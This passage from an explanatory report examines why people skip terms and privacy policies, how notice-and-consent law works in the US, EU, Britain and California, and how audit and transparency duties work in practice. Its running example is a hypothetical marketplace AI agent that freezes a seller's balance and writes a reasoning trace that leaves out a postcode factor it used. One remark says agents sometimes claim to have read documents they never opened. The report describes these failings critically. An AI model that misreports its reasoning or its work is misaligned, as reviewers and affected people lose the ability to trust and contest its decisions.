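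Making terms harder to miss seems to add very few readers. In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, recommended that online software sellers show the licence beside an "I agree" button instead of behind a link at the bottom of the page. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), tracked 47,399 households across 81 software sellers, some of which already used such buttons. Readership was about 0.36 percentage points higher at the sellers that used them, or fewer than four extra readers per thousand shoppers. She concludes that people skip the contract because they don't expect to gain much by reading it, not because it is hard to find.

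### A first-born child and a kidney

Browsing records show how long a page was open but not what the reader missed, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 students to join it. Of these, 74% used a quick-join option to accept the privacy policy without seeing it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The average student spent 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% missed these clauses.

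In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to express more concern about privacy. The terms now required users to hand over a kidney, instead of a child, within six months at their own expense. This time, 77.6% of participants skipped the privacy policy, half spent 32 seconds or less on the terms, and 83.4% accepted them.

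When the researchers asked the older participants to describe any concerns, only four mentioned the kidney clause. Some of the other 496 may have noticed it and taken it for a joke, but few people could have found one paragraph among 4,741 words in half a minute.

Elsewhere in the same survey, the older participants gave a very different account of their habits, reporting that they spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. Self-reports are therefore poor evidence that people read terms.

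The NameDrop studies also have a weakness. The older participants had little reason to read because little was at stake. They believed they were helping to evaluate a site before its launch, and they had been told in the invitation that they could delete their accounts afterwards. But the software shoppers read even less, although they were spending real money.

### What it would cost to read everything

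People may skip these documents because there are too many to read. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year, once each. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They used industry data to estimate that the average person visited 1,462 different sites a year. To express this time in money, they valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, to include the employer's loss, and an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average wage.

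| Where she reads | Policies a year | Hours | Value of an hour | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 467 | 78 | $35.86 | $2,791 |
| At home | 995 | 166 | $4.48 | $743 |
| Total | 1,462 | 244 | | $3,534 |

Reading privacy policies would take a person 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, which is more than half the time people then spent online. The national cost came to $781 billion a year, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, has since said that she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

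Skimming a policy for a few facts can take longer than reading a typical policy should take. McDonald and Cranor asked 212 people to find the answers to five simple questions in a policy, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median time ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

The calculation explains why nobody reads everything, but the camera seller only needs to read the terms of the services her business depends on. Suppose there are ten. *Designing for Understanding* (2026) reports that terms for social media services average more than 6,000 words. Terms of that length take 24 minutes to read, so if all ten were that long, she could read them once a year in four hours.

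She may still have good reason not to read the marketplace's terms. If she values her time at $20 an hour, reading them costs her $8. She can't negotiate them, so she could only protect herself, perhaps by moving her balance to her bank every evening. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $4,180 to a freeze, avoiding that risk is worth $4.18, which is less than the cost of reading. If the chance is one in a hundred, reading is well worth it, but she doesn't know the chance, and she is unlikely to find it in the terms.

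The reasons people give fit this explanation quite well. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) questioned 182 American undergraduates about online click-through agreements. Students often said they didn't read the agreements because they were too long, they were all the same, or there was no choice but to agree.

### Simpler, shorter and better timed

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that recommended techniques for simplifying privacy policies, such as clear titles and concrete examples, had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they disclosed. They used a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which people might be expected to care about privacy, and pretended that it would help to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Participants saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy,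 ranging from one that used none of the techniques to one that used them all, or, in the control group, a blank screen.

The deliberately alarming policy stated that the researchers would sell participants' answers and pass them to insurance companies. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Chilton reported that "people were very pleased with our policy", and so was the group that had seen a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures were useless, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting data to reassure colleagues who might suspect them of bias.

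The same article describes an experiment by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz in which 1,441 people read extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies, either old, vague versions or new ones that openly described practices such as scanning emails. People who read the vague versions were as likely as the others to believe they had agreed to these practices, even when they found them highly intrusive. A suspended seller may similarly assume, without ever checking, that she must have agreed to the freeze somewhere.

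Other experiments have had better results. In a second study, on a simulated music website, Plaut and Bartlett found that people who saw a shorter agreement understood more of it and were more likely to refuse it. The rise in refusals matters more for consent, because it means the information changed some people's decisions.

Timing also seems to matter. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review for the British government, listed shorter terms and summary tables among the promising techniques. After running six online experiments, the team listed both as having mixed evidence in its guide for businesses (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019). The guide recommended giving information in short chunks at the moment people need it. To get more people to open the terms, it advised telling them how long reading would take and when they had their last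 chance to read before deciding. The marketplace could show a two-sentence warning about freezes when a seller's balance first passes $1,000, instead of on page nine of its terms.

Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, found that short, focused privacy disclosures helped people make better decisions. Their participants had a reason to read, because they were playing for chances to win a cash prize. According to slides by Spurlino, one of the researchers, participants played 30 rounds, each time looking for five "red flags" in a privacy policy, each with a 50% chance of appearing. Accepting the policy paid off only if it contained two or fewer, while rejecting it earned half the reward for certain. Irrelevant details made people reject good policies, and wordiness made them accept bad ones.

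Clear writing mainly helps people who are already looking for something, which may explain why Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that it had so little effect. Their participants had no particular reason to care what the policy contained.

Designers can also make people slow down. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app, then gave each parent its privacy policy in one of six designs and a six-question quiz. Parents who saw plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, and 17% passed the quiz by answering at least five questions correctly. In the best-performing design, seven illustrated slides that parents could not rush through followed the plain text, and 42% passed. With fewer than fifty parents in each group, even this difference was not statistically significant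 after correction for multiple comparisons. Parents who failed after seeing the slides could review them and try again, but 22 of the 48 in that group never passed.

In three of the designs, parents could consent regardless of their quiz score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented anyway, almost exactly the same rate as among those who passed. Across all six designs, 85% said they understood the privacy terms. A company that relied on its users' clicks, or on their own reports of understanding, would not have known that most of them had failed the quiz.

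People do respond to notices that offer an immediate choice, though their response may have little to do with reading. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) studied banners that ask permission to use cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors. Volunteers installed a browser extension that varied the banners they saw on thousands of websites over a week and carried out their choices where it could. Changing the colours or order of the buttons made little difference, but hiding "reject all" behind an extra click clearly reduced rejections. Many people closed the banner, and many of them wrongly believed that this meant refusing cookies.

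### Software that reads for people

Lin estimates that people would gain more from choosing once, in their browser, than from any improvement to the banners, mainly because repeated choices take so much time. Software could apply the same principle to terms by checking every contract against limits that a person states once.

Engineers built tools to check terms automatically long before language models. A standard called P3P let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that a browser could compare with its user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor noted in 2008 that most people were unfamiliar with it. In a dataset of 148,552 visits, Bakos and colleagues found that only two shoppers downloaded EULAlyzer, a program that reviewed software licences.

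Language models remove most of the effort of reading terms, since they can summarise 6,000 words in seconds and answer questions about them. They could even make the informed-minority hypothesis plausible again. In the example of the $50 program, more than 200 buyers in a thousand had to read the licence and refuse bad terms before the company would gain by offering better ones. If 250 in a thousand used personal agents that rejected any licence without support, the company would do better to include support, even if hardly any buyers had read the licence themselves.

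For this to work, the agent must be willing to reject the terms, and its user must have an alternative. A plain summary could tell the camera seller that the marketplace's AI agent may freeze her balance overnight, which is more than nearly any seller knows now. But she would still have to accept the terms or give up most of her income. The summary also has to be accurate, and current agents sometimes claim to have read documents they never opened.

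### A reader who has lost her income

Almost everyone in these studies was deciding whether to accept something, and most had little to lose. The camera seller, by contrast, is reading about her own suspension, has $4,180 at stake, and wants to find a mistake. We can't infer from the NameDrop experiments that she would spend only 51 seconds reading the document.

Some evidence suggests that people read more when they have a reason to. In the 2009 paper by Bakos and colleagues, shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or gave its software away, which may have made them suspicious. In a survey of 92 law students described in the same paper, only 4% said they generally read online contracts, but almost 60% said that the type of seller, the price or the particular term could prompt them to. The survey relied on self-reports, however, and even the shoppers dealing with small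 companies or free software rarely read anything. None of the sign-up experiments involved stakes close to losing an income.

Even people who want to understand a document can fail to. The parents who had to pass a quiz before they could consent had a reason to study the policy the second time, but most failed again. The seller would have more time and far more motivation, but she might also be frightened, short of money and unsure which entries in a technical record matter.

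A marketplace could learn more by studying real suspensions. It could give half its suspended sellers a short explanation and the other half the full record, then compare how many in each group found a planted or known error and got it corrected. It would have to correct every error it knew about as soon as the test ended, because these sellers, unlike the people who signed up for NameDrop, would be losing money.

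## Notice and consent in data protection law

The documents that so few people read exist largely for legal reasons. Notice-and-consent regulation lets an organisation use personal data once it has told people about the use and they have agreed or not objected. American companies have worked under a version of it since the 1990s, which has provided a long test of whether telling people can make up for a lack of real agreement. European law took a different approach, which led to specific rules on automated decisions like the camera seller's suspension.

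### How the American rules narrowed

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practice in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It had five principles:

- Nobody should keep a secret system of personal records.
- People should be able to find out what an organisation records about them and how it uses this information.
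- They should be able to stop it from using the information for a new purpose without their consent.
- They should be able to correct their records.
- The organisation should make sure its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

Only one of these principles mentions consent, and it covers only new purposes. An organisation would have to follow the other principles whatever people had agreed to.

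Congress applied similar principles to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, but not to most private companies. When online shopping spread, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, used a different list of principles. Its 1998 report to Congress, *Privacy Online*, named notice, choice, access, security and enforcement, and treated notice as the most fundamental. Like the 1973 code, the list did not directly limit what an organisation could collect. The FTC found that only 14% of the commercial websites it sampled told visitors anything about how they handled data. In 2000 it asked for a general online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one.

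The FTC could still act against a company that deceived its customers by breaking its own privacy policy. A company that promised little was less likely to break its policy, so lawyers had good reason to write long and permissive ones. The legal scholar Fred Cate criticised the narrowing of fair information principles to notice and consent in "The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles" (2006).

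Choice often meant only that people could opt out or go elsewhere. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, for example, banks must tell customers about their privacy practices and let them opt out of some sharing with outside companies. If a customer throws the letter away, the bank may share her data. Her silence would fail at least the first of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, since she may never learn that she had a choice.

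### Telling and asking in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is one of the six it recognises.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Consent | A seller agrees to receive advertising by email |
| Contract | The marketplace uses her bank details to pay her |
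| Legal obligation | It reports her sales to the tax authority |
| Vital interests | A hospital looks up an unconscious patient's allergies |
| Public task | A tax office works out what she owes |
| Legitimate interests | The marketplace screens accounts for fraud, unless her interests outweigh its own |

Under all six grounds, the organisation must also tell people who it is, why it wants the data, which ground it relies on and what rights they have. There are some exceptions, such as when people already have the information. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) calls this prospective transparency because it comes before the processing. The GDPR also provides for retrospective transparency, which lets someone trace how an organisation reached a particular decision.

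Informing people how their data is used and asking for their consent are separate duties, and an organisation can fulfil either without the other. A tax office must explain how it uses people's data, but people cannot stop that use by refusing consent. A company that explains everything still breaks the law if it has no legal ground for using the data. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million for breaching both duties. Google had scattered important information about personalised advertising across several documents, and it had relied on a pre-ticked box, which would not have counted as consent even with a clearer notice.

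European data protection law doesn't support the argument that transparency can substitute for consent. The marketplace could publish its agent's log every night and would still need a legal ground for using the seller's data. The law doesn't settle the moral question, though, because legislators can be wrong.

The GDPR also sets a stricter standard for consent than American notice-and-choice does, because people must agree freely and by a clear act. Felzmann and colleagues point out that, in practice, companies mostly get this agreement with a privacy policy and a tick box, which falls well short of genuine informed consent.

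### Limits of managing one's own privacy

The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the model behind notice and consent "privacy self-management". In "Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma" (2013), he argues that it would fail even if people were rational and well informed, because they deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one, and because the harm often comes from combining data that looked harmless when they gave it away.

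Suppose the camera seller tells a courier when she is at home, an insurer what her stock is worth and a camera forum which town she lives in. Each disclosure is reasonable, but a burglar who combined them could work out where to find valuable cameras and when nobody will be there. If she deals with 20 companies, 190 different pairs of them could combine their data, and she can't assess that risk because most of those combinations don't exist yet. A personal agent that read every policy for her would save her a lot of time, but it couldn't report deals the companies had not yet made.

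Solove calls this a dilemma because the obvious alternative, a legal ban on risky uses, would take the choice away from people who want them. "Murky Consent" (2024) proposes a middle course. Solove argues that most consent to data use is a fiction, both in the United States, where people supposedly agree by doing nothing, and in Europe, where they agree by clicking. He says the law should stop treating consent as either present or absent and recognise a murky kind that gives companies only a weak licence. A company relying on it would have to seek agreement properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Solove calls this "consent without magic", a reference to Hurd's phrase about the moral magic of consent.

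The seller's ticked box fits this description well. It could allow the marketplace to check her account for fraud but not to freeze her whole balance overnight, which she had no reason to expect. But if the marketplace has to be loyal and careful whatever she clicked, those duties provide nearly all her protection, and it is unclear how much the click adds. It does at least distinguish her from the man who left a camera with her, because he never clicked anything.

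### The notice that is short enough to read

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, describes a transparency paradox in "A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online" (2011). A notice that covers every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for people to read or understand. A summary is readable but leaves out important details. For example, "We use automated tools to keep our marketplace safe" is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't tell sellers about overnight freezes.

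The paradox is less severe when everyone cares about the same detail. One sentence could warn sellers that software may freeze their balance before any employee reviews the case. But a buyer might care more about who receives his address, and a seller with a disability might care more about whether the agent penalises slow replies. The marketplace would have to guess what each reader needed to know, and it has some incentive to leave out details that matter to them.

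Nissenbaum proposes judging a flow of data by the norms of the setting it comes from. Patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist and would be shocked if she sent them to their employer. If companies had to respect such norms, notices could be short because they would need to mention only departures from them. This seems right for medicine, where the norms are old. But people have hardly begun to form expectations about AI agents, so for now a notice limited to what people don't expect might have to cover almost everything the agent does.

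### Other people's data

Reading the notice and refusing consent may not protect people either. In "Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent" (2014), Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a company can often infer what one person withheld from what other people disclosed. They call this the tyranny of the minority, because the few who disclose can make everyone else's refusal ineffective.

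In a well-known example, analysts at the American retailer Target studied the purchases of women who had disclosed their pregnancies by joining its baby-shower registry. They identified about 25 telling products and used them to estimate how likely other shoppers were to be pregnant, even though those shoppers had only bought things like lotion and vitamins. Alan Mislove and colleagues found something similar in social networks in "You Are Who You Know" (2010). When 20% of users revealed attributes such as their university department, the researchers could often infer those of the rest with over 80% accuracy, because people with the same attributes tend to be friends.

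Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument applies to the seller's postcode. If the agent treats her more harshly because other people nearby committed fraud, it learned that pattern from their records. Even if she had refused to let the marketplace train on her history, the agent would have treated her just as harshly. For the same reason, showing her everything the marketplace holds about her would not reveal the pattern.

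This is the strongest of these criticisms because better notices, more free time and a real power to refuse would not solve the problem. Somebody would still have to decide for everyone whether a fraud-detection agent may use postcodes. Barocas and Nissenbaum add that consent works in medicine partly because patients waive only a few protections, while professional duties keep the rest in force. Data protection law needs similar background rules if consent is to serve its limited purpose.

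### Keeping notice without consent

In "Notice After Notice-and-Consent" (2019), Daniel Susser argues that companies should keep writing notices. He accepts the criticisms of notice-and-consent but thinks they count only against consent. In his view, critics find that notices don't prepare people to waive their rights but overlook what else notices could do. He would separate notice from consent and use notices for other purposes.

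People often use information about things they never agreed to. A driver who sees a sign for a speed camera slows down, though nobody asked his permission to install it. A seller who knew that her account could be frozen overnight could move her balance to her bank every evening, keep delivery receipts and open a second shop elsewhere. These precautions might get her through the month, but they would not make the freeze rightful.

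Notices also help people other than the reader. Regulators can hold a company to a published promise. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy in the Clinton administration, argued in 2002 that the notices required of American banks had a useful side effect, because the banks had to find out where their data went before they could describe it. A marketplace drafting a notice about its agent might discover that nobody had set a limit on how much the agent could freeze.

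One objection is that notices falsely reassure people. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all their information confidential. Separating notice from consent might reduce this problem. A company that can't use its notice as proof of agreement has less reason to write it as a legal defence, and could state plainly that it is informing people, not asking for their agreement.

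Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, treat a right to an explanation as part of informed consent. They argue that people can't give complete consent to an algorithm in advance, because companies go on to use data in ways nobody predicted. In their view, a company's willingness to explain itself later gives people the assurance of trust they lacked when they signed up. One of their examples is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019 and received a limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think she had a right to know what happened and why.

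This explains well why someone who agreed to a relationship is owed explanations as it develops. But Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis when a company may properly act without consent. That is a serious limitation, because people who had no say need an explanation at least as much. Susser's approach, like the GDPR's information duties, covers them too.

### Article 22 and its three gateways

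Article 22 of the GDPR deals with decisions that software makes alone. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only through one of three gateways:

1. *Contract.* The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
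2. *Law.* EU or national law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards.
3. *Explicit consent.* The person has expressly agreed.

Transparency does not give an organisation a legal ground for making automated decisions, and it is not enough even when the organisation has one. An organisation that relies on contract or explicit consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. So even someone who has expressly agreed to an automated decision keeps the right to challenge it. This makes sense because she agreed to the method before she knew what it would decide about her.

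The camera seller trades under her own name, so the GDPR would protect her if she lived in the EU, and losing most of her income is surely a significant effect. The marketplace would have trouble with every gateway. Her terms don't mention an AI agent, so she has not explicitly consented to one. The contract gateway is difficult because European regulators read "necessary" strictly, and an employee could have reviewed the case. To use the law gateway, the marketplace would have to find a statute that authorises automated suspensions. Without one, the suspension would be unlawful however much the marketplace published about it.

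These rules do much less for the man whose share of the money is in the frozen balance. Data protection law protects people whose data someone processes, and the agent may have held no data about him.

### When a score is a decision

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the decision-making between them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method only in outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

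The EU Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The bank would owe an explanation it couldn't give, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would owe none because it had formally decided nothing. The same gap could open if the marketplace's staff almost always followed fraud scores bought from an outside firm.

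The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person has objected. Under American notice-and-choice, by contrast, a company may generally proceed until the person opts out.

### Why an algorithm is not an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars had argued for years about whether this gives them a right to an explanation of a particular decision. According to Kim and Routledge, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought the GDPR mostly required general information in advance, while Selbst and Powles interpreted it more broadly.

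In February 2025 the court largely adopted the more generous reading. The person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data in reaching the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people need the information to express their view and contest the decision. Most people couldn't use a page of coefficients to do that.

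The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The marketplace could write, "With five refund demands instead of nine, you would have received a warning." The seller could check that sentence against her own records and dispute two of the demands. But the explanation could be true and still leave out her postcode, so the requirement to describe what the company *actually* applied is important. A reasoning trace that omitted the postcode would seem to fall short of that requirement, although the court was dealing with credit scores, not language models.

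Companies can protect trade secrets, but they may not simply refuse to explain a decision. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

### From permission to safeguards in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to the government's guidance page *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. The new rules on automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D, took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

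A British organisation no longer needs one of the three gateways for most automated decisions. It needs an ordinary legal ground, and must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Littler notes that similar restrictions to the old ones still apply to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

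If the camera seller lived in Britain, the marketplace could therefore rely on its legitimate interest in stopping fraud, provided it had weighed that interest against hers. It would not need her consent to the agent, but it would have to tell her about the decision and let her challenge it. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

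How much the new safeguards protect people will depend on how the regulator interprets them. A decision falls under these rules only if no human was meaningfully involved, so a company might try to avoid them by having an employee click "approve". On 31 March 2026, the regulator opened a consultation on its updated guidance.

### The EU's two omnibuses

The European Commission proposed two packages of amendments in November 2025. One, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on it on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), and Parliament approved it in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). It has been in force since July. The other package would amend the GDPR and is still only a proposal, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

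The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. Under its version, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove one of the marketplace's main problems, because it would no longer matter that an employee could have looked at the seller's account. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

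The proposal would also weaken some duties to inform people. The Commission wanted to exempt organisations from giving information in some simple, low-risk relationships. EDRi reports that the Council's draft limited this exemption to cases where the person actually has the information already. The package would also repeal a 2019 regulation that requires online platforms to give business users reasons for suspending them. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes that regulation as partly redundant because it overlaps with the newer Digital Services Act.

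The proposals more clearly reduce the need to ask for consent. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that under the Council's position, websites could set cookies for six listed purposes without consent and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Companies could also use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy campaign group, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would let companies do almost anything. That probably goes too far, because people would keep a right to object and companies would still need safeguards, though noyb thinks these add nothing to existing law. The group is right that companies would not have to ask users first.

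The member states agreed this position on 21 October 2026, the day the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once Parliament has its own position.

### California lets companies choose an appeal

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making in 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. A company must give notice before it uses such software, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let people opt out.

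Of these laws, California's comes closest to letting people simply refuse automated decisions, because it gives them a right to opt out. But a company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A California lender can therefore either let applicants refuse the software or let them challenge the result. The right to opt out also has exceptions for some software used in hiring and allocating work.

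The camera seller might not benefit. Freezing her balance might count as a decision about financial services, but suspending her does not fit easily under any of the listed subjects, because she is neither an employee nor a contractor of the marketplace.

| | EU, Article 22 | Britain, since February 2026 | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may software decide alone? | With contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent | With an ordinary legal ground, but stricter rules for specially protected data | In the listed fields, unless the person has a right to opt out and uses it |
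| What must the company tell people? | That it makes such decisions, and the logic involved | That it has made such a decision about them | Its plans before use, and the logic on request |
| How can people challenge the result? | Human intervention and a right to contest | Human intervention and a right to contest | A human appeal, if the company offers one instead of an opt-out |

### Contesting instead of agreeing

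None of these laws lets transparency alone replace consent. Britain comes closest to letting transparency and contestation together replace it, and California explicitly allows this when a company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out. The EU still permits decisions by software alone only on one of three grounds, but two of them don't depend on consent to automation.

Contestation (the power to challenge a decision before someone able to reverse it) is a reasonable alternative to consent. Almost nobody gives valid consent by ticking a box, whereas an appeal lets the seller respond to something that has happened to her. It can also protect someone who would have agreed too readily.

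The power to appeal is still weaker than the power to refuse. Someone can refuse in advance without giving a reason or losing anything while she waits, but by the time she appeals she has already lost her income, and she has to persuade a reviewer and may fail. Many people won't try. Suppose an agent suspends 1,000 sellers, 100 of them by mistake, and 30 of those 100 appeal. If the reviewer reinstates 24, the other 76 remain wrongly suspended.

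A British marketplace may suspend sellers without their consent because an Act of Parliament allows it on certain conditions. These include telling people and hearing their challenges, but meeting those conditions without the Act would not have given the marketplace legal permission. Morally, this looks like authorisation by a democracy, which has limits for a seller who votes in another country.

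The value of the challenge depends heavily on the reviewer. British law requires the organisation itself to provide human intervention, so the seller's first appeal may go to a marketplace employee. If that employee has only the log and a reasoning trace that omits the postcode, he will probably see nine refund demands in an hour, agree that this looks like fraud, and confirm the suspension.

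## Who reads logs, registers and audit reports

When a seller appeals, at least one person reads the record. The employee who confirms the camera seller's suspension has read the trace for her case, even if it misled him. But nobody appeals most of the agent's decisions, so publishing their records does little good unless someone else reads them.

### Five thousand hours a day

Suppose the marketplace's agent makes 50,000 decisions a day, from small refunds to suspensions, and writes a reasoning trace of about 1,500 words for each. At 250 words a minute, each trace takes six minutes to read. Reading them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours every day. Checking the traces against the logs would take more time.

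Seven people could read a 1% sample, or 500 traces, in a working day. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the agent makes 50 mistakes a day, and the sample contains half a mistake on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so on about six days out of ten the readers would find nothing, however careful they were. Over a year, they would see about 180 of the agent's 18,250 mistakes.

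Sampling is much better at measuring how often the agent goes wrong. After 30 days, the readers would have seen 15,000 traces and about 15 mistakes, enough to put the true rate between 0.6 and 1.6 in a thousand. A regulator could use the rate to compare marketplaces, and a new seller could use it to decide where to trade. The rate doesn't help someone whose wrongful suspension is among the 99% of decisions nobody read.

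The readers could do more good by choosing which decisions to read. If 400 of the day's decisions freeze a seller's money, reading all of them would take 40 hours, less than the random sample takes, and would include every wrongful freeze. Outsiders can do this only if the marketplace publishes its records in a form that lets them pick out the freezes.

### Records that never appear

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such software for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

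In "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that their software didn't "substantially" assist anyone. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was exempt or broke the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

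Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, the level below which American regulators commonly see a warning sign. An impact ratio compares the rates at which software selects different groups. If it selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.8. The software may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a good reason to decide that the law did not apply to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the law lets an audit leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice. A reader would have to notice that disclosure and work out whether the omission mattered.

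After an audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Publishing a document therefore achieves little if the official who checks it doesn't know what to look for.

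The department also relied on complaints, and the auditors found that it had received only two about hiring software in two years. Part of the explanation is that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. But applicants also often don't know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know about the software are unlikely to complain about it or look for its audit.

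Governments have been slow to publish their own records too. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the country's public Algorithm Register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024).

That percentage somewhat overstates the gap. The organisations described 167 of the systems as experimental, and DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every AI system has to be in the register. The register has also grown since 2024. The more lasting problem, which the Court of Audit found, is that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk because this reduces their obligations. They had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems. As in New York, organisations help decide whether they have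 to publish, even though they might prefer not to.

### Records that appear in great numbers

The European Union's public database of content moderation decisions receives more records than people could read one by one. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, hide a listing or suspend an account over its content. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to the database, which opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed its first 100 days and found that eight large social media platforms alone had submitted 353 million statements, or about 41 every second.

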